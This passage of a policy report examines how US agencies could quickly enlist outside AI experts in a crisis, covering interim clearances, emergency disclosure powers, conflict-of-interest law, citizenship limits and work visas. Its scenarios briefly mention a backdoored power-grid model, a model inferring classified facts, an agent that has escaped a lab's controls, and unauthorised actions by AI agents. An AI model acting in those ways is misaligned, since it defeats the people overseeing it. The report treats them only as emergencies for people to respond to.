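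An interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons data, NATO information or material on secure communications. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to compartmented intelligence only if the office that controls that intelligence agrees. Some agencies add so many restrictions of their own that an interim clearance is of little use.

DCSA does not publish the average time for an interim clearance or the share of contractor applicants who get one, so it is hard to say how quickly one arrives. The nearest government-wide figures are for preliminary determinations, which allow about 80% of workers to start a job before vetting is complete. By the end of fiscal year 2028, agencies are supposed to make these decisions within 45 days for most high-risk jobs and 25 days for moderate-risk ones. But a preliminary determination does not give access to classified information, and even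 25 days would use up more than half of a six-week deadline.

An agency can also pay for priority processing, which adds to the more than $5,000 it pays for a first Top Secret clearance. This speeds up the investigation but not the adjudication, so the agency would also need the adjudicators to promise a quick decision, and ideally a named official to follow up on each case.

### Moving and keeping a clearance

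Some outside experts already hold a clearance through another agency or a contractor. Under reciprocity, the new agency should accept that clearance without starting again. The Department of Energy's *Reciprocity Checklist* (2013) told officials not to ask for a new questionnaire, reread the old investigation or order new checks unless an exception applied. The exceptions included interim clearances and Top Secret investigations more than seven years old. A newer directive governs reciprocity. For contractors, it still allows further checks if significant unfavourable information has come to light.

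Transferring an existing clearance is the only ordinary route that can fit a three-day deadline. Transfers within the Defense Department took up to two days in the spring quarter of 2026. Transfers between agencies can take weeks or months, even when the person's clearance is higher than the new job requires. Contractors' staff sometimes face the longest delays.

Nobody knows how common such delays are. GAO found in January 2024 that the government had no reliable data on how often agencies honour each other's decisions. Of 31 agencies surveyed that year, 22 named poor and incomplete computer records as their main difficulty, according to MeriTalk. The government also now monitors clearance holders continuously, and an unresolved alert about someone's finances, for instance, can block a transfer even though the person is still doing classified work in the old job. Contractors told DCSA in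 2026 that they had no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

A clearance can also lapse. The Institute for Law & AI says that contractor staff need a new one after more than 24 months without access to classified information. Under the regulation, people who stay with the same contractor may regain access without a new investigation if they are still eligible and their last investigation is current, so the limit mainly affects those who leave. An engineer who moved from an intelligence contractor to a frontier lab three years ago would have to apply again, though a recent favourable decision may speed up the process. The current reforms reserve full initial vetting for people who have been away from government for more than five years, which could help those who return sooner, once agencies have the systems to apply the rule. Clearing people before a crisis would still require a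 way to keep their clearances active.

### Emergency powers

Several rules allow access without a full clearance, and the broadest is in Executive Order 13526. When it is necessary "to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland", an agency head or a designee can disclose classified information to someone who is otherwise not eligible to see it. The order does not require a background check first, and its text does not limit recipients to US citizens.

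This authority fits the power-grid case well. If intelligence officers learn what signal switches on the model's backdoor, they could tell an uncleared specialist that same day. It fits the satellite leak less well, because gaps in coverage may not pose an imminent threat to life, and officials could disagree about whether the case involves defense of the homeland. The order also requires agencies to share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and to report each disclosure to the office that produced the secret. The authority suits a briefing on one fact much better than six weeks of work on a classified network. An official who has never used it may also hesitate, because it is easier to blame one person for sharing too much than for sharing too little.

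Other powers are narrower:

- ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) covers one-time access as well as interim clearances. According to training material from USALearning, one-time access lets a government worker with an active Confidential or Secret clearance see material one level higher for a short project. It does not cover compartmented intelligence, and the person cannot have it again for a year.
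- An intelligence directive on OMB.report lets heads of intelligence agencies grant temporary access to compartmented information during national emergencies, hostilities involving US personnel or other exceptional circumstances. The access ends with the emergency, or after a year at the latest.

The President can grant interim clearances by order. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed the *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025). It immediately gave interim Top Secret and compartmented clearances to a list of White House staff for up to six months, and let the White House Counsel add names. A similar order could clear a list of AI experts in a day.

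Interim access can continue without the investigation that is supposed to follow. One of Trump's closest aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process and repeatedly declined to begin it, according to an MS Now report discussed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The aide has since received a clearance. The article, by a former intelligence official, accepts that a new administration cannot leave posts empty for six months, but objects to interim access when no investigation follows. For AI experts, an order could address this by ending access automatically if a completed questionnaire does not arrive within a week. That would not catch a skilled spy in the first few days, so the most sensitive intelligence should still go to as few people as possible.

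### British vetting

Britain's system has similar levels. A Security Check covers regular access to Secret material and Developed Vetting covers Top Secret, and applicants need a sponsor for both. In 2023 the vetting service aimed to complete a Security Check in 25 working days (about five weeks) and Developed Vetting in 95 (about 19 weeks), but it had been missing the Developed Vetting target. Because these are older targets and not current results, they can be compared only loosely with the American averages. A Security Check that met its target would just fit a six-week deadline if everything else were ready, while Developed Vetting would fit only the six-month deadline.

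### Work that needs no clearance

The Institute for Law & AI recommends clearing experts to Secret or Top Secret even if they may never need it, because nobody can predict what a crisis will involve. This is sensible for experts the government recruits before an emergency. But requiring a clearance to start work during one would keep out experts who could do most of the job without classified information.

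A frontier model's weights and logs are confidential company property, but that does not make them classified. The same is true of most evidence from a lab's own incidents, such as the unauthorised actions by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026. The table applies this distinction to the two examples from the Institute's scenarios and two emergencies at a lab.

| Task | Does it need classified information? |
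|---|---|
| Searching the grid model for a backdoor | Usually not, as the evidence belongs to the operators and the developer |
| Comparing a suspected trigger with intelligence on the attacker | Yes |
| Writing tools to find similar backdoors elsewhere | No, unless they contain a classified detail |
| Reading the satellite model's answers to see what it revealed | Yes, because the Defense Department treats them as classified |
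| Testing how models draw hidden conclusions from harmless public facts | No |
| Stopping an agent that has escaped a lab's controls | Usually not |
| Finding how someone copied a lab's model weights | Usually not, though naming a foreign culprit may depend on intelligence |

The work in the satellite case is the hardest to divide between cleared and uncleared people. Uncleared researchers could build a practice version in which a model pieces together something harmless, such as an invented company's delivery schedule, and use it to develop filters that stop the model from reaching such conclusions. Cleared staff would then test the filters on the real answers. This would be slower than using one team, and the practice version might miss whatever made the real leak possible.

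Work can also become classified halfway through. An uncleared specialist might lose access to their own results after discovering that the grid model's backdoor matches a method US intelligence agencies keep secret. Agencies can reduce this risk by deciding at the outset which findings would be sensitive and giving the work likely to produce them to someone with a clearance.

Dividing the work also depends on having cleared people who understand AI well enough to turn classified information into useful unclassified questions. Such a person might ask the outside team to check how the model responds to a certain kind of date format, without describing the intercepted message that prompted the question. One good go-between could provide enough questions to occupy a dozen uncleared researchers, but the intelligence agencies would have to trust that person to judge how much each question reveals.

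## Conflict-of-interest rules

Security officials decide whether to trust an expert with secrets, while ethics officials review the expert's finances. Researchers from frontier labs may find the ethics review harder to pass. The Institute for Law & AI points out that many of them hold stock options, restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date) or profit participation units. A serious finding about a leading model could change the value of these holdings.

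The main rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know that they, or certain people and organisations close to them, have a financial interest in it. The law applies equally to unpaid experts and people who serve for a week. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. Prosecutors do not have to show that the interest changed anyone's advice.

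### The elements of section 208

A *particular matter* is a decision or action focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). This includes a regulation for meatpacking plants but not a safety rule for every employer in the country, so a rule that applied only to frontier labs would probably qualify.

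One of the regulation's examples resembles the power-grid scenario. In it, the government's overall response to the invasion of a US ally is too broad to count, but a decision about closing a particular pipeline in the war zone does. An expert with shares in an AI company could therefore help plan the national response, but would have to step aside from any discussion of switching off that company's model.

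Taking part *personally* means doing the work or actively supervising someone who does it. Taking part *substantially* means making a contribution of some significance, even if it does not settle the outcome. Advice and investigation both count, so the rule still applies to experts who leave the final decision to an official. Peripheral help does not count. For example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire. Someone who only sets up the computers for a model test is probably also exempt, but the person who designs the test is not.

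A *financial interest* is any potential gain or loss, whether from shares, a salary, a debt or a job offer. The rules apply only if the matter an expert works on would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest, which means a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any amount. Effects that arise only through the general economy do not count, and a separate exemption covers diversified mutual funds, so few experts would have to worry about their retirement savings.

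Section 208 also covers the interests of the employee's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation where the employee works or serves as a director, and of anyone with whom the employee is negotiating or has arranged a future job. A researcher on unpaid leave from a lab therefore still has a conflict, even after giving up every share, because they still have a job to return to. An academic who starts negotiating for a job at a lab during a crisis would also have to stop working on matters that affect that lab.

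Academics can have conflicts through their university's contracts, even if they own no shares and are not looking for work. In another of the regulation's examples, a company pays a university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. One of the university's researchers may review the company's heart device for the government, because the review will not affect the university's contract, but may not review the dialysis device. A professor whose university tests a lab's new model under contract could face the same problem if an agency wanted the professor to review that model independently.

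A separate conduct rule covers the appearance of bias. Even employees with no financial interest in a matter must consider whether a reasonable person would question their impartiality, for instance because a company they worked for in the past year is a party to it. The agency can still authorise the work if its need for the employee's work outweighs the concern, so these cases are easier to resolve in an emergency.

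### Small holdings and private companies

Some small investments are exempt. An employee can hold up to $15,000 of stock in the companies affected by a matter that involves specific companies. The limit rises to $25,000 if some of those companies are not parties to the matter. For general rules, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total. A spouse's and minor children's holdings count towards each limit. The $15,000 figure was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. In August, the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities*, which lists the agency's rule changes, included none on these exemptions.

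The exemptions do not cover shares in private companies, because the stock must trade on a public market. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Until a company lists, even a $500 share disqualifies its owner from a matter that would affect the company, unless the agency grants a waiver. A listing would help only people with small holdings. It might not help people with options, since the regulation's definition of a security includes common and preferred stock but does not mention options.

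Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is already publicly traded. Office of Government Ethics guidance generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as also affecting its parent. A university researcher with $10,000 of Alphabet stock and no other affected investments could therefore assess a DeepMind model. A DeepMind employee with the same holding could not, because the exemption covers the stock but not the employer's own interest.

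### What special government employee status changes

Many short-term experts would serve as special government employees (SGEs), a status for appointees who, by the agency's good-faith estimate at the start, will work no more than 130 days in any 365. The days do not have to be consecutive. Someone working five days a week would reach 130 in 26 weeks, and someone working every day would reach it in less than 19. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto adviser, left that role in March 2026 after using up 130 nonconsecutive days, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

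The most useful difference is that section 209, which bars most federal employees from taking an outside salary for their government work, exempts special government employees (SGEs), even if the government also pays them. It also exempts unpaid staff who are not SGEs. But a researcher who stays on a lab's payroll is still its employee, so section 208 continues to treat the lab's interests as the researcher's own.

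| Rule | Regular employee | SGE |
|---|---|---|
| Work affecting one's own financial interests (section 208) | Banned | Banned |
| Salary from an outside employer for government work (section 209) | Banned | Allowed |
| Representing others to the government while serving (sections 203 and 205) | Banned on most matters | Banned on cases the SGE has worked on and, after more than 60 days' service in a year, on any case before the same agency |
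| Contacting the government for someone else about one's own past cases (section 207) | Banned for life | Banned for life |
| Contacting one's former agency on any matter (section 207) | Senior staff banned for a year | The same, but only after at least 60 days' service in the final year |
| Deferring tax on a forced sale of shares | Possible | Not possible |

Section 209 allows regular government employees who have completely left a company to stay in its pension or stock bonus plan. But the stock still counts as a financial interest under section 208, because the exemption for employee benefit plans does not cover stock bonus plans.

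Ethics officials find most conflicts through financial disclosure. Experts list their assets, income, debts and outside positions, usually on a confidential form, although senior posts lasting more than 60 days can require a public one. New staff generally have 30 days to file, so a three-day emergency could be over before the form arrives, but Section 208 still applies from the first hour. An agency in a hurry would do better to ask immediately for a short list of employers, shareholdings and job offers, including those of the expert's spouse, and collect the full form later. An interim rule published in July 2026 exempts certain career employees from ethics reporting, but would not help temporary experts.

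After experts leave government, section 207 bars them from some attempts to influence officials on someone else's behalf. A lifetime ban applies to matters they worked on that involve specific parties, such as one company's model. A two-year ban applies to those they were officially responsible for but did not work on. Neither ban stops a researcher from returning to a lab and working on the same model, and an exception lets former officials supply purely technical information under procedures the agency accepts.

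The Institute for Law & AI warns that post-service restrictions could interfere with an expert's work long after a brief appointment ends. They matter most for people whose jobs involve talking to the government, and would hardly affect an engineer who never deals with officials. For example, a METR evaluator who had helped CAISI assess a model could not later press CAISI, on METR's behalf, to change that assessment.

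### A researcher with $3 million at stake

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at Lab A, a private company, holds unvested stock units worth $2 million, a quarter of which vest in two months. She also owns $1 million of vested shares that cost her $100,000. An agency appoints her as an unpaid SGE, and Lab A continues to pay her salary. The agency first asks her to assess a dangerous model made by a rival, Lab B.

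Lab A is not a party to this assessment but could profit from it. If a bad report might take Lab B's model off the market, and Lab B's customers would probably switch to Lab A, the effect on Lab A is likely to be direct and predictable. The regulation treats a drug reviewer who owns stock in the maker of the only competing drug the same way. That reviewer may continue with $20,000 of listed stock, which is below the $25,000 limit. The AI researcher has $3 million of unlisted equity in Lab A, so no exemption applies. If the report raised Lab A's value by 1%, she would gain $30,000.

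The result could be different if Lab B's customers had a dozen comparable models available, since any benefit to Lab A might then be too speculative to count. The same might be true if she only had to find a backdoor in one customer's copy. An ethics official would need to know a lot about both the task and the market to decide.

The agency next asks her to assess Lab A's model. This time her employer is directly involved, and a report that cut the lab's value by 10% would cost her $300,000.

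**Recusal** is the fastest remedy. It takes effect as soon as the expert stops working on the matter and usually requires no written statement. A colleague can support the recusal by screening her incoming work and sending anything that affects Lab A to someone else. She could still help with other tasks, but the agency would lose one of the people who know Lab A's model best. Screening does not let her do anything that section 208 forbids.

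**Selling** would be slow and expensive. She cannot sell unvested units, only forfeit them, and private companies often restrict sales of vested shares. She would also have to resign from Lab A with no arrangement to return. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, said he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he was leaving for good, and few people would give up equity for a few weeks of government work. She would forfeit $2 million in units, while 60 days of basic pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale is about $27,000.

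Tax would add to the cost. Regular employees who must sell can request a certificate of divestiture before the sale, which lets them defer capital gains tax if they reinvest in permitted assets such as Treasury bonds. The U.S. Code (2015) excludes SGEs from this relief, and the Code of Federal Regulations still excluded them in February 2026. The researcher's gain on her vested shares is $900,000, so at the top federal rate of 23.8% she would owe about $214,000, plus any state tax.

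**A waiver** would let her keep both the job and the shares. The official who appointed her must know the full details and grant the waiver in writing before she starts work on the matter. They must also find that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of her work. Relevant factors include the amount at stake, its share of her wealth, how much discretion she would have and how much the agency needs her, but not her good character. The official has to consult the Office of Government Ethics only when practicable, so a waiver could in principle take only hours.

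A waiver is conceivable for Lab B's model if she only runs tests that other people design and interpret. A waiver for Lab A's model would be harder to justify, because it would be hard to argue that $3 million and her main job are insubstantial.

The rules are more lenient for members of federal advisory committees. Their agency can certify that its need for them outweighs the potential conflict, taking into account how rare their skills are. They may also work on general policy that affects their employer, if they own no stock in it beyond the small-holding limits. An expert who spends a week reading a failed model's logs, the kind of person a surge would need most, gets neither concession unless the work is part of such a committee.

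A simpler solution for Lab A's model is not to appoint her. Section 208 applies only to people working for the government. As Lab A's representative, she can explain how the model works, run tests that federal staff request and hand over the results. The agency would still need someone able to check the results, but everyone would know that she represented Lab A's interests.

### Contractors and borrowed staff

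Contractors' employees are not federal employees, so section 208 generally does not cover them. Purchasing rules instead require the agency to look for organisational conflicts of interest, which concern the supplier as a company.

Suppose a government agency hires Lab A to assess Lab B's model. Lab A's objectivity is doubtful because it competes with Lab B. Lab A may also see confidential information that would help it win customers. If it helps write the requirements for a replacement model, it could tailor them to its own product. Officials call these problems impaired objectivity, unequal access to information and biased ground rules, respectively.

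The agency must avoid or reduce significant conflicts of this kind, or have a senior official waive the rules in writing. It could bar Lab A from bidding for the replacement, which would address the problem of biased requirements. It could also separate the assessment team from Lab A's product staff, which helps to protect Lab B's information. Separating them does much less to keep the assessment objective, because Lab A profits from a harsh report whichever team writes it.

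Suppliers that do not sell AI models, such as federally funded research centres and testing nonprofits, have fewer of these conflicts, though income from a lab could still create one. If they lend experts to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, those experts count as federal employees under section 208, a criminal conflict-of-interest rule that may not apply to them personally if they work under a contract. An agency could choose a contract for this reason, but it could not then supervise the experts as closely as its own employees.

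### The removal of Collin Burns

An expert can lose a government post because of past employment even when the ethics rules allow the appointment. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Burns left less than a week after taking office, but Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that he was still being brought on board when the department selected Chris Fall. An earlier version of Mitchell's article said that Burns would leave CAISI.

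Accounts of why Burns left also differ. A Commerce official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, while a spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. NDTV cites reports published at the time saying that officials forced Burns out because of his work at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

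Neither account mentions an ethics rule that required Burns's removal, and section 208 does not disqualify anyone merely for a past job. If Burns had still owned Anthropic shares, he would have needed to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of matters affecting the company. The impartiality rule could also have kept him out of matters in which Anthropic was a party for a year after he left the company. Those limits would have been awkward for the head of an office that tests frontier models, but there were ordinary ways to handle them.

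If the reports are right, Burns lost the post because of his former employer's standing with the administration. An expert recruited in a surge could be turned away for the same reason, even after complying with every ethics rule. A company's standing can also change quickly. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later. An agency that relied heavily on one company's current or former staff could lose many of its experts at once.

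### Whether to relax the rules in a crisis

Strict rules protect the government from capture, in which officials come to treat an industry's interests as the public's. They also make it harder to steer contracts toward a favored lab. An expert who finds a power-grid model unsafe will probably have opinions about what should replace it, and the contract for the replacement could be worth far more to a lab than a researcher's salary.

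Outside experts may also learn rivals' secrets. A Lab A researcher working temporarily for the government might study Lab B's model and learn a training method that took Lab B years to develop. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, but she cannot forget the method when she returns to Lab A a month later, so Lab B might reasonably refuse to cooperate with her. Strict rules can therefore sometimes save time, because a company may open its systems sooner to someone who does not work for a competitor.

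Section 208 covers the interests of an employee's own organisation but not those of its donors, so even full enforcement would not address the objection to Ben Buchanan's White House appointment that the Washington Examiner described. Disclosing major funders would address that objection more directly than tighter limits on owning shares.

The case for relaxing the rules is that few people understand the newest models, and many of those who do have a financial stake in a lab. If the government excludes all of them when a model fails, it may have to rely on the company that built the model, which has the largest conflict of interest. A biased assessment might still be more useful than none if the decision is due in three days and the agency knows the likely direction of the bias.

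As with outside funding, the rules should depend on the task. Technical work is also easier to check than policy advice. If a researcher reports that a certain input switches on a backdoor, someone else can repeat the test, whereas a recommendation to shut down a rival's model depends on judgement about risks and alternatives. Agencies would still need an independent reviewer for technical work, because a biased tester can also mislead by leaving tests out. A university or nonprofit researcher with no stake in the result would be a better reviewer than someone from another lab. If a Lab A researcher tests Lab B's model, adding a reviewer from Lab C would not be enough, since Labs A and C would both gain from a harsh report.

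Making this distinction in law would probably take an act of Congress. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt interests by regulation only if they are too remote or inconsequential to affect someone's work, and $2 million in stock would be hard to describe that way. Congress could extend the advisory-committee test to SGEs who do technical work in a declared AI emergency, so that an agency could weigh its need for an expert against the conflict. The public can already request copies of individual waivers, though agencies may withhold some details. Agencies could publish emergency waivers automatically once the crisis had passed, which would let rival companies see who had examined their models and what that person stood to gain.

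## Citizenship requirements and work visas

An expert who passes the ethics review may still be unable to help because of nationality. US employment and secrecy rules determine whether the government may pay non-citizens or show them classified information. Separate immigration rules, which apply to frontier labs as well as federal agencies, determine whether non-citizens may work for a new host at all.

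### How many AI researchers are not citizens

The best recent figures cover students and new graduates. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities. The Institute for Law & AI cites the same report for a higher figure, 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded in 2022. The two figures may count different degrees or years. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earn more than 50% of AI-related master's degrees. According to EIG, a Washington research group, 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad.

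Figures for people already at work mostly record birthplace rather than citizenship. An older CSET report found that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, seven of them from China. Any of the 11 who have become US citizens could apply for a clearance. Percentages also can't be converted into reliable headcounts, because estimates of the whole workforce range from about 40,000 to 285,000, depending on who counts as an AI worker.

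Planners can reasonably assume that about half of younger researchers are non-citizens. The share is probably lower among senior people, who have had time to naturalise, though Indian and Chinese citizens can wait many years for permanent residence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already in the United States have stayed, but that fewer now seem to be arriving.

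### Federal jobs

A 1976 executive order reserves ordinary competitive federal jobs for citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions. Most of the quick appointments that a surge would use fall outside the competitive service, so the order matters less for them than a restriction in Congress's annual spending laws. That restriction forbids agencies to pay employees based in the continental United States unless they are citizens or belong to a few other groups, mainly permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, and refugees and asylees who have declared that they intend to seek citizenship. These groups do not include researchers on temporary work visas.

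The ban has an emergency exception that allows temporary employment "in the field service" for up to 60 days, which matches the length of a critical-need appointment under Schedule A. But "field service" traditionally means offices away from an agency's headquarters, so lawyers would have to decide whether someone in Washington examining a failed power-grid model qualifies. The Defense Department is exempt from such bans under a separate law, so it could pay a non-citizen whom CAISI could not, although more of its work requires a clearance.

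An agency also needs a hiring authority. The Institute for Law & AI points to a Schedule A exception that lets an agency hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available. The agency would normally have to look for a citizen first, and the exception does not lift the ban on pay.

A contract avoids most of this because the ban covers the government's own employees, not a supplier's. If CAISI hired METR, for example, METR's foreign staff could do unclassified work unless the contract required citizenship.

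### Limited access to classified information

Non-citizens cannot hold a security clearance, but a few can get a limited access authorisation, which lets them see certain classified information for one project. Executive Order 12968 permits this when an agency has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their country of citizenship. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life.

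Contractors' employees who are not citizens can be given access to information classified no higher than Secret, and they cannot see intelligence information, nuclear weapons data or material on secure communications at any level. They must have a rare skill that is urgently needed for a particular government contract, and there must be no readily available citizen who holds or could get a clearance.

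These conditions favour people from close allies. A British researcher who has spent the past decade in London and Boston might qualify to help with the power grid. A Chinese citizen who arrived five years ago almost certainly would not, because American investigators could not check the years in China and little classified information can be released to China. In the satellite case the authorisation would help hardly anyone, since much of the material concerns intelligence. It is also unlikely to come faster than an ordinary clearance, because the checks go back so far. In a true emergency, the power to disclose secrets to uncleared people may be more useful, as it has no citizenship test.

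### Entry to government laboratories

Nationality rules can also affect unclassified work at federal laboratories. In February 2026, managers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, verbally told staff about a new three-year limit on foreign researchers' stays. Graduate students and postdocs would get two years and could apply for a third, and the acting director would personally approve every agreement, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026). House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected in a letter that the limits would also restrict NIST's work with industrial researchers, especially in new fields where companies depend on foreign talent.

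On 6 March the acting director emailed staff that NIST had no ban on any nationality and no cap on length of stay, Boulder Reporting Lab later reported. But NIST was still reviewing its security rules and had not restored the original end dates of contracts it had already shortened. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Anyone planning to bring in experts quickly would find these unsettled rules harder to work with than a published cap, because NIST could not promise months ahead that a foreign expert would be allowed in when needed.

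The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved on 31 March, bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The ban lists no exception for permanent residents, but it does not apply to people who are also American citizens. Only the energy secretary or the head of the nuclear security agency can waive it, person by person, after certifying to Congress that the visit serves national security.

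Elsewhere in the system, many foreign visitors need a check against intelligence records before they start. The department recommends applying 45 days ahead, which is three days too long for a six-week deadline. In urgent cases, a consultation with counterintelligence officers can replace the check, but not if the visitor is coming to take a job. For sensitive technology and the riskiest countries, officials cannot use this alternative until 60 days after the request. Completed checks last two years, so a laboratory could run them on likely helpers in advance. The order also exempts foreign "emergency response and medical personnel", though its drafters probably meant fire and ambulance crews.

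A bill introduced in August would tighten the rules by barring citizens of those four countries and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The bill would have little effect on the weapons laboratories, but Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits across the whole system in fiscal year 2025, according to a letter published by Senator Lee's office (2026).

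### When helping counts as working

Suppose a frontier lab finds a backdoor in its own model and asks a foreign researcher at a nearby university to help for three weeks. The researcher doesn't need a clearance, but their visa may allow them to work only for the university.

Working for free does not reliably solve this. Immigration rules define an employee as someone who provides services for pay "or other remuneration", which can include benefits in kind. Genuine volunteering for a charity falls outside the definition, but labour law generally prevents a company from using volunteers for work it would normally pay for, such as searching a commercial model for backdoors. Employers can also be strict. Stony Brook University tells staff on H-1B visas that they may not work for anyone else without separate authorisation, and may not accept honoraria. It is safest to assume that three weeks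 of debugging counts as employment even if unpaid, but that a phone call about the researcher's published work does not.

A work visa mistake would hurt the researcher more than the lab. The lab risks a fine, but the researcher could lose legal status and damage a later application for permanent residence.

One way around the problem is for the expert to keep the same employer. If METR has a contract to test a lab's model, a foreign METR employee who does the testing is still working for METR. The employer must check that the task fits the job described in the visa paperwork, since a change of duties or workplace can require an amended petition. Working remotely from the usual office avoids a change of workplace.

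### How each visa ties a person to a host

When the expert has to work for the new host directly, the delay depends on the visa.

| Status | What it ties the person to | What a new host needs | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, for specialist workers | The employer that petitioned, and the job described | Its own petition, with an approved labor condition application | When the petition is filed |
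| O-1, for people of extraordinary ability | The employer or agent that petitioned | Its own petition, with evidence of the person's standing | On approval |
| J-1 research scholar | The sponsor's exchange programme | The sponsor's written approval of a short consultation | Possibly within days |
| F-1 student, still enrolled | The university and course | University authorisation for training that forms part of the course | Days to weeks |
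| F-1 graduate in the first year of practical training | Work related to the degree | No new government filing | Almost at once |

For an **H-1B** visa, a new employer files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The petition includes a labor condition application, in which the employer promises to pay the going wage. The Department of Labor has seven working days to approve that application, but it notes that an employer may already hold one covering the same work. A lab that kept a suitable approved application ready could save more than a week.

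Once the petition is filed, the researcher can begin work without waiting for a decision. According to the law firm MyAttorneyUSA, this rule covers a second, concurrent job as well as a change of employer. Stony Brook University, however, tells staff that each employer needs an approved petition. A university that waited for approval could delay the researcher's start by three weeks or more.

The annual limit on new H-1B workers makes it much easier for a lab to employ an academic part time than to hire one outright. The limit applies to companies but not to universities, so many academics on H-1B visas have never been counted against it. They can take a second job at a company while they keep their university post, but if they resigned to join the lab full time, they would usually need to be selected in the annual lottery.

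The **O-1 visa** has no annual limit and suits leading researchers, but its holders cannot start work for a new employer as soon as the petition is filed. The petition also takes longer to prepare, because lawyers must document prizes, publications or other signs of distinction and obtain an opinion from experts in the field.

Professors and research scholars on a **J-1** visa may give occasional lectures and short consultations outside their programme. The sponsor, often the university, must agree in writing that the work relates to the programme and will not delay it. If the consultation is paid, the scholar acts as an independent contractor. Since no government office has to approve the request, a postdoc on a J-1 could reach a lab sooner than a famous professor on an O-1. A few days of advice fit this rule well, but two months of full-time work would be hard to describe as incidental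 to the programme.

**Student status.** Enrolled students can work off campus mainly through training that is part of their course. After graduating, they can apply for a year of practical training in their field. They may work for several employers during that year and only have to report each one to the university. Science and technology graduates can extend the training by two years, but each employer must then sign a training plan. Graduates in their first year of training are therefore the easiest visa holders to bring in.

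Since 15 September 2026, the government has admitted student and exchange visa holders for a fixed period of at most four years, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy news* (2026). Many doctorates take longer, so more students will need an extension partway through. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) explains that the administration is also considering a $100,000 fee on practical training. The fee could leave fewer recent graduates with flexible work authorization.

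### Times, fees and the H-1B disputes

Ordinary petitions can take months. For an extra fee, USCIS offers premium processing, which takes 15 business days for H-1B and O-1 petitions, according to Emory University's *USCIS to Increase Premium Processing Fee*. Those three weeks would use up half of a six-week deadline. A frontier lab could easily afford the fees. The premium processing fee rose to $2,965 in March, according to Vanderbilt University's *Increase to USCIS Premium Processing Fees* (2026). Expedited applications for some work permits cost $1,780. Ordinary H-1B fees total between $2,000 and $5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

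A much larger charge, the $100,000 payment that President Trump imposed on new H-1B petitions in September 2025, is in dispute. It applies mainly to petitions for people outside the country, and a year later he extended it to 21 September 2027. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the agencies' rules for collecting it, and in late September a California judge blocked it again, including the extension. The government has appealed both rulings. *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, in Hindustan Times, reports that by late October USCIS had begun to approve petitions without the payment, some of them after the 15-day period had passed. *Good News as US Begins Visa Approval After Court Issues Order*, by Ibemere, reports that the agency has indicated it would collect the money if the government won its appeals, so an employer that files now still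 runs some risk of owing it.

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would add a separate charge of $103,265 to every petition that counts towards the annual limit. This would include petitions for students and others already in the country, most of which did not require the 2025 payment. The charge would not apply to extensions, changes of employer or petitions from bodies exempt from the limit, such as universities.

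A lab that hires another company's H-1B engineer during a crisis should therefore not have to pay either charge. The charges apply to first-time applicants, for whom timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. Employers normally enter the lottery in March for jobs that start in October. Since a rule change in December 2025, the lottery has favoured higher wages, which helps frontier labs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Under an order Trump signed in September 2026, officials must also consider whether an employer has recently laid off American workers, which could count against some large technology companies.

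### Experts who are still abroad

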